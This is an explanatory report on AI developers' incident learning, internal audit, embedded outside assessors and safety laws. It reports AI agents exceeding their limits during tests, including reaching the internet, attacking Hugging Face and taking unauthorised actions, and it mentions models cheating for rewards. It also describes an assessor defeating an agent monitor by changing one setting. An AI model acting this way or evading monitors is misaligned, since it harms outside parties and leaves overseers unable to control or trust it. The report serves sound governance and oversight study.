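Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a separate test in which it was meant to have internet access.

All four of Anthropic's test incidents and the Hugging Face attack began before OpenAI's first disclosure on 21 July, so neither company could have learned from the other's account in time. The incidents therefore don't show that AI developers fail to learn from one another. The two companies had separately arrived at similar practices. Both tested models with reduced safeguards, relied too heavily on the test environment to contain them, and didn't monitor the tests closely enough.

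The series of incidents at OpenAI is stronger evidence of a failure to learn. The company's agents reached the internet in May, June and July, and the staff who restarted the tests worked for the same company as staff who knew about some of the earlier cases.

Both companies had also published accounts of the underlying behaviour well before the summer. A decade earlier, OpenAI had written about models that cheat for rewards. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in the safety documents for earlier models. These accounts showed only that researchers knew about the problem, though their frankness could easily have led a reader to think it had been fixed.

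People also dismissed some automated warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes treated correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement on 27 June. Better detection won't prevent this, and may make it worse if it produces more warnings than reviewers can investigate properly.

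The known incidents probably make detection look faster than it is, because they exclude those that no company has found. Anthropic found its first three after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search, and the fourth because of an outside review. A company that never searches its old records will have fewer incidents to report.

### How companies share what they learn

AI developers share lessons mainly by publishing them. Anthropic's decision to search its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure is the clearest evidence that this works. Anthropic also built simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, tested its own models in them, and urged other developers to search their records.

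Hugging Face published its own analysis on 29 July, with contributions from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers, executives and others in the industry were pressing OpenAI hard to share what it had learned. OpenAI presented some findings at a security conference in early August. It also reported the flaws to the maker of the compromised software so that the maker could fix them for everyone.

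Companies still choose what to leave out of their incident reports. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's report was less technical than Hugging Face's and omitted the instructions OpenAI had given its agents. That omission limits what others can learn. Anthropic had concluded that the wording of its own instructions probably contributed to its incidents, but other developers can't check whether their tests use the same wording as OpenAI's.

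Publication also depends on each company's willingness to disclose embarrassing incidents. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents, according to The Decoder. None of the companies' accounts describes a shared register like NATO's portal, where a tester could look up every known case of a given failure, such as a model attacking outside systems after getting stuck on an impossible task. Anthropic has said it will set up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. This would cover the sharing part of a lessons-learned team's job, but not the follow-up.

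### Who follows up

No developer has publicly described a permanent team whose main job is to follow up on incidents until practice changes. Such teams may exist under other names. The published accounts mention security responders, alignment researchers, lawyers and consultants, most of whom presumably had other work to return to. Anthropic's teams for monitoring and for the quality of training environments do some of this work, but only for one type of problem.

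Outsiders also can't tell whether the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May reported it to anyone, or how many smaller incidents never led to a public account. They don't know whether OpenAI has since finished its rules on who may stop a test.

A developer could answer the most useful of these questions without revealing any secrets. A year after each serious incident, it could publish the list of remedies it promised and mark each one as dropped, unfinished, in place or tested. Whoever holds a designated post should be responsible for the list, because the person in charge may not stay for a year, and none of OpenAI's three heads of Preparedness did.

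## Internal audit, outside assessors and legal duties

If an AI developer publishes the remedies it promised after an incident, its own managers decide which ones to mark as tested. They have a stake in the result, and outsiders can't check it. Banks and other large companies deal with this problem by using internal auditors, who report to the board. Few AI developers have given auditors a role in safety, but since the spring of 2026 two developers have let outside assessors work in their offices, and governments have begun to write some duties into law.

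### The three lines model

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, which auditors call "lines". The first line runs the work and handles its everyday risks. The second line, which in a bank includes the chief risk officer, sets rules for the work, advises on it and monitors it. Internal auditors form the third line and examine how well everyone else manages risk.

In the helicopter example, the dispatchers are in the first line and the lessons-learned officer is in the second. An internal auditor would sample old cases instead of investigating the coordinates. The auditor would look for evidence that someone had tested each remedy, and tell the commander's superiors how many had stalled because the lessons office had an empty post.

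Safety staff at AI developers are harder to assign to a line. Engineers who build a chatbot's filter are in the first line, because the filter is part of the product. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in the second. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes decisions or challenges those made by others. An officer who approves a release has that decision to defend, so they need checking as much as any other manager.

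### Internal audit at AI developers

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued for internal auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He expects them to find weaknesses that managers miss and to give the board a more accurate picture than it gets from the executives it oversees. Employees could also take concerns to them. Schuett admits that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits, that audits slow work down, and that much depends on whether the auditors are able and willing to find fault.

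*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares practical options using auditing standards and examples from other industries, but doesn't test any of them at an AI company.

#### What auditors would examine

An audit can look at the model itself, at the systems around it, or at how people make decisions about it.

| Level | A question an auditor might ask | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
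|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the filter block requests for help with weapons? | Quickly, as attackers find new methods | High |
| System | Would staff notice a misused account and respond? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the people who approved a release have the authority and the evidence? | Slowly | Low |

Auditing decisions is the cheapest option because it mostly takes interviews and documents, but it can miss bad practice at a company whose paperwork is in order. Before its large data breach in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it left known software flaws unfixed. Gomez and colleagues therefore want audits at all three levels.

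They don't discuss the diversion of safety staff to other work, but an audit of governance seems well suited to finding it. An auditor could compare a safety team's mandate with what its members did last quarter, count the vacant posts, and check how long each manager has been in the job. No one else at an AI developer is known to collect this information for the board.

#### Who would do the auditing

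A developer's own auditors get to know the company and can follow a remedy for years. They also work inside its security perimeter, so the company doesn't have to share secrets with outsiders. Outsiders may still dismiss the results because the company is auditing itself. The people best qualified for the job probably already work on safety at the same company. They could end up auditing protections they designed, unless the company makes them wait before auditing their old team. Hiring them would also leave the safety team short of staff.

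An outside firm can start sooner and has experience from other industries. But it knows less about how the company works, needs access to sensitive material, and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an internal head of audit plans the work, brings in specialists and keeps the most sensitive evidence in-house. This takes more coordination and carries some risk of confusion over who is responsible for a finding. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

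#### How often they would audit

Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly audit has to serve for at least three releases, which rely on findings that are about six months old on average.

Auditing too often would pull safety staff away from their work. If each audit takes two weeks of a safety team's time, a yearly audit takes up 4% of the team's year and quarterly audits take up 15%. Gomez and colleagues suggest reserving repeated audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident.

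A company can also order a quick review when something unexpected happens. These reviews are less thorough and take six to eight weeks, which can be up to half the time between two releases. Software can check some controls continuously with little disruption, but it is expensive to build and someone has to check it too.

#### What they would see

Organisation charts and board minutes are the least sensitive evidence. Written procedures are more sensitive, because they could help an attacker get around a safeguard. Interviews and incident records can expose how staff behave under pressure. Technical evidence, such as system logs and the files that make up a model, is the most dangerous to leak.

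An auditor who can't interview staff or read incident records can confirm only that a policy exists. At Boeing, audits of the 737 MAX found that employees had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

Companies can limit the danger without refusing access. In 2025, for example, OpenAI let the evaluation company Apollo Research read the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to state openly that they can give only limited assurance.

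#### What companies have promised

Few AI developers mention internal audit in their safety frameworks. In their study of twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest score for it.

| Company | Internal audit score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% |
| Anthropic, G42 | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI | 0% |

Even Microsoft's framework doesn't make clear whether its auditors would assess the risks or only check that people followed procedure. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are listed on the stock market, where internal audit is standard, but their frameworks give auditors no role in AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public and will probably need auditors for their accounts anyway. Extending those auditors' work to safety should cost less than starting from nothing, though financial auditors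 would need technical help.

Companies scored somewhat better on audits by outsiders. G42 received 90% for promising an annual audit, and Anthropic received 75% for promising a roughly annual review. Anthropic's review covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, so the reviewer could confirm that an executive had read a report on a model's dangers without assessing whether the executive's decision was sensible.

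Internal audit could expose understaffing, short tenure and the diversion of staff to other work. But auditors can't hire anyone or return a diverted researcher to the team, so the board has to act on what they find.

### Protections borrowed from independent agencies

A board also depends on what safety staff tell it, and at OpenAI the chief executive controls who serves on that staff. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, sees this as the main flaw in the company's arrangements. If the Preparedness team found a danger and the Safety Advisory Group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing, and the board might not learn enough to object.

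Caputo's model is the American independent agency. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can't dismiss them without good cause. The bank pays its own costs from interest on government securities, so politicians can't punish it through its budget. Caputo proposes three similar protections for OpenAI's safety staff:

- The company couldn't freely remove members of the Preparedness team or the Safety Advisory Group.
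- The board would have to ratify appointments, and not merely be consulted.
- A separate pot of money, which didn't depend on the company's growth, would pay for both groups.

Setting aside money to pay safety staff would help with understaffing. At a 4% return, a developer would need $1.25 billion to pay for 50 staff at $1 million each a year, including overheads. The largest developers could afford this. The money wouldn't guarantee the staff any computing power, which executives would still control.

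Protection against removal would partly address short tenure. It might have kept Aleksander Madry in charge of Preparedness when OpenAI moved him to other research after nine months, but it would have made no difference to Jan Leike, who resigned. The rule would have to cover reassignment as well as dismissal, since AI developers usually move safety staff instead of firing them. Such a rule could also protect junior researchers from being diverted to other work.

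Caputo criticises the yearly rotation of the Safety Advisory Group's members, which leaves little room for institutional memory, but he doesn't propose fixed terms. A developer could add fixed terms of three years for six members, with two terms ending each year. A chief executive would then have to wait one to two years to replace a majority.

A protected team that turned out to be incompetent would be hard to replace, and Caputo accepts that such teams would slow the company down. Formal powers can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days and most of the directors lost their seats. A safety team that relies on the board for protection can lose that protection if the board is replaced. Caputo thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

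### METR at Anthropic

Outside assessors don't depend on the company for their careers, and its managers can't reassign them to a product launch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the company much less likely to monitor it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have struggled to find this flaw.

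Anthropic expanded the arrangement in October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

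Other assessors get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- Assessors in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public.
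- METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wants outsiders to see the safety evidence and report their conclusions because it can't publish all of it without helping criminals or competitors. It also requires assessors to hold no shares in the company.

These terms came from hard bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, weeks after their chief executives had promised assessors editorial freedom. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. Both companies still choose their own assessors, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has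 some reason to soften its findings.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further terms.

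| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some results published |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, especially in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
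| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller study planned for 2027 |

Altman had promised "employee-like" access in September, but Transluce says it won't have this. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although such models have caused some of the company's worst incidents. But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted version of its findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

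Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

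The rule on conversations could keep important evidence about staffing out of a published report. If a researcher said that managers had taken three colleagues off a monitoring project to finish a product, Apollo Research could publish this only with OpenAI's agreement or with records to prove it. Outsiders lack this kind of evidence of diversion, and it would probably come out in a conversation.

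Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of the process, including which employees Apollo Research may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come largely from the companies' own announcements. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's role complicates the programme further, because an organisation that helps to debug a model may later have to judge its own repairs.

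Short visits limit what assessors can follow up. If they find problems at a steady rate and each takes three months to fix, they will see only a quarter of the fixes completed during a four-month stay, and none during a six-week stay. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

Embedded assessments also take skilled people away from other tasks. Few organisations can do them, and Charnock and colleagues expect those organisations to move staff from their own research and from testing new models before release. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it can't hire quickly enough, these assessments could leave other safety work outside the companies short of staff.

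### What METR's reviews found

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and its staff saw much more evidence for one review than for the other.

The October review is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic offered METR employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

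The assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also read one confidential document, and examples in it that were missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

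Anthropic gave METR extensive private data as well as the confidential report for the November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic's models had by then crossed it.

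According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is better evidence for deep access than the October review, because METR's team found more acceleration than they had expected, and the finding bears directly on a safety threshold.

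Readers have to take some of METR's conclusions about risk on trust, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced them, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. METR was able to disclose that the redactions mattered.

Neither review was intended to examine how Anthropic staffs its safety teams. When assessors find weak monitoring, the board still has to find out whether the monitoring team is too small, too new or too busy with launches. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be able to interview employees and attend meetings. Assessors could use that access to answer such questions if the agreed scope included them.

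### European duties

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act sets requirements for developers of the most capable models. Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025. Its eighth commitment, on responsibilities and resources, resembles the three lines model. Signatories must decide who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who monitors that management, and who assures the board that all of this is adequate.

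The Code treats one division of these roles as sufficient. A board committee oversees the risks, the executives in charge of research and products manage them, another executive monitors the work, and a head of audit or someone similar provides assurance. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies may use either their own staff or outsiders for assurance. The monitoring executive must not also be responsible for research or product development. At OpenAI, the head of safety reports to a vice president whose job also covers research, so the company would need to give the monitoring role to someone else or show that its own arrangement is adequate.

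The Code requires boards to ensure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. This is the clearest legal safeguard against understaffing, and the requirement on computing power would have been useful to OpenAI's Superalignment team. But the Code sets no minimum amounts, so a regulator would have to prove that a particular team had too little. It also has no specific rules on borrowing safety staff for other work or on how long they should stay.

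In many cases, the Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Those tests can show that a safeguard has failed, but not why the team responsible lacked time to fix it.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance that will ensure it is carried out, and how the company manages risks from its own use of its models. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

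The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors and senior officers at least once a quarter.

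These protections could help expose diversion only in some cases. If a company's framework promises that a certain team will review every model, and managers move that team to product work, an employee can report the broken promise. If the framework doesn't mention the team, there may be nothing to report unless the danger is already severe. A researcher moved to a product team may also fall outside the law's definition of protected safety staff, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

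Companies have a reason to promise less when the law enforces their promises. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance that sets no binding rules on its internal use of models. Anthropic has also shared with Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law.

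Illinois has stricter checks. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The auditor could ask whether the people named in a framework still work at the company and still do the job. But like California's law, SB 315 mainly tests companies against what they themselves have written.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which might include evidence about staffing that no assessor has been allowed to publish. But it comes after the harm and may take years.

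### The White House accord

The most specific deadlines come from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

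The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. They could use the time to learn how each company operates. But if they also help write the standards, they may later be reluctant to admit that the standards are too weak.

The accord has already had some effect. OpenAI presented its four assessors partly as a way to meet its commitments, and Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access. Both companies had promised embedded assessments before they signed, so the accord may only have made it harder for them to back out.

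The requirement for an internal safety team matters most at xAI, where Parmy Olson counted two or three safety staff in March. A deadline for forming a team addresses understaffing only if the team must be large enough for its work. A deadline alone also doesn't stop managers from diverting its staff to other work, or its leader from leaving within months. The January standards could address all three problems by requiring companies to report vacancies, reassignments and changes of leader to their auditors. If the standards require only that a team exists, xAI could comply by designating its few existing safety staff as a team.
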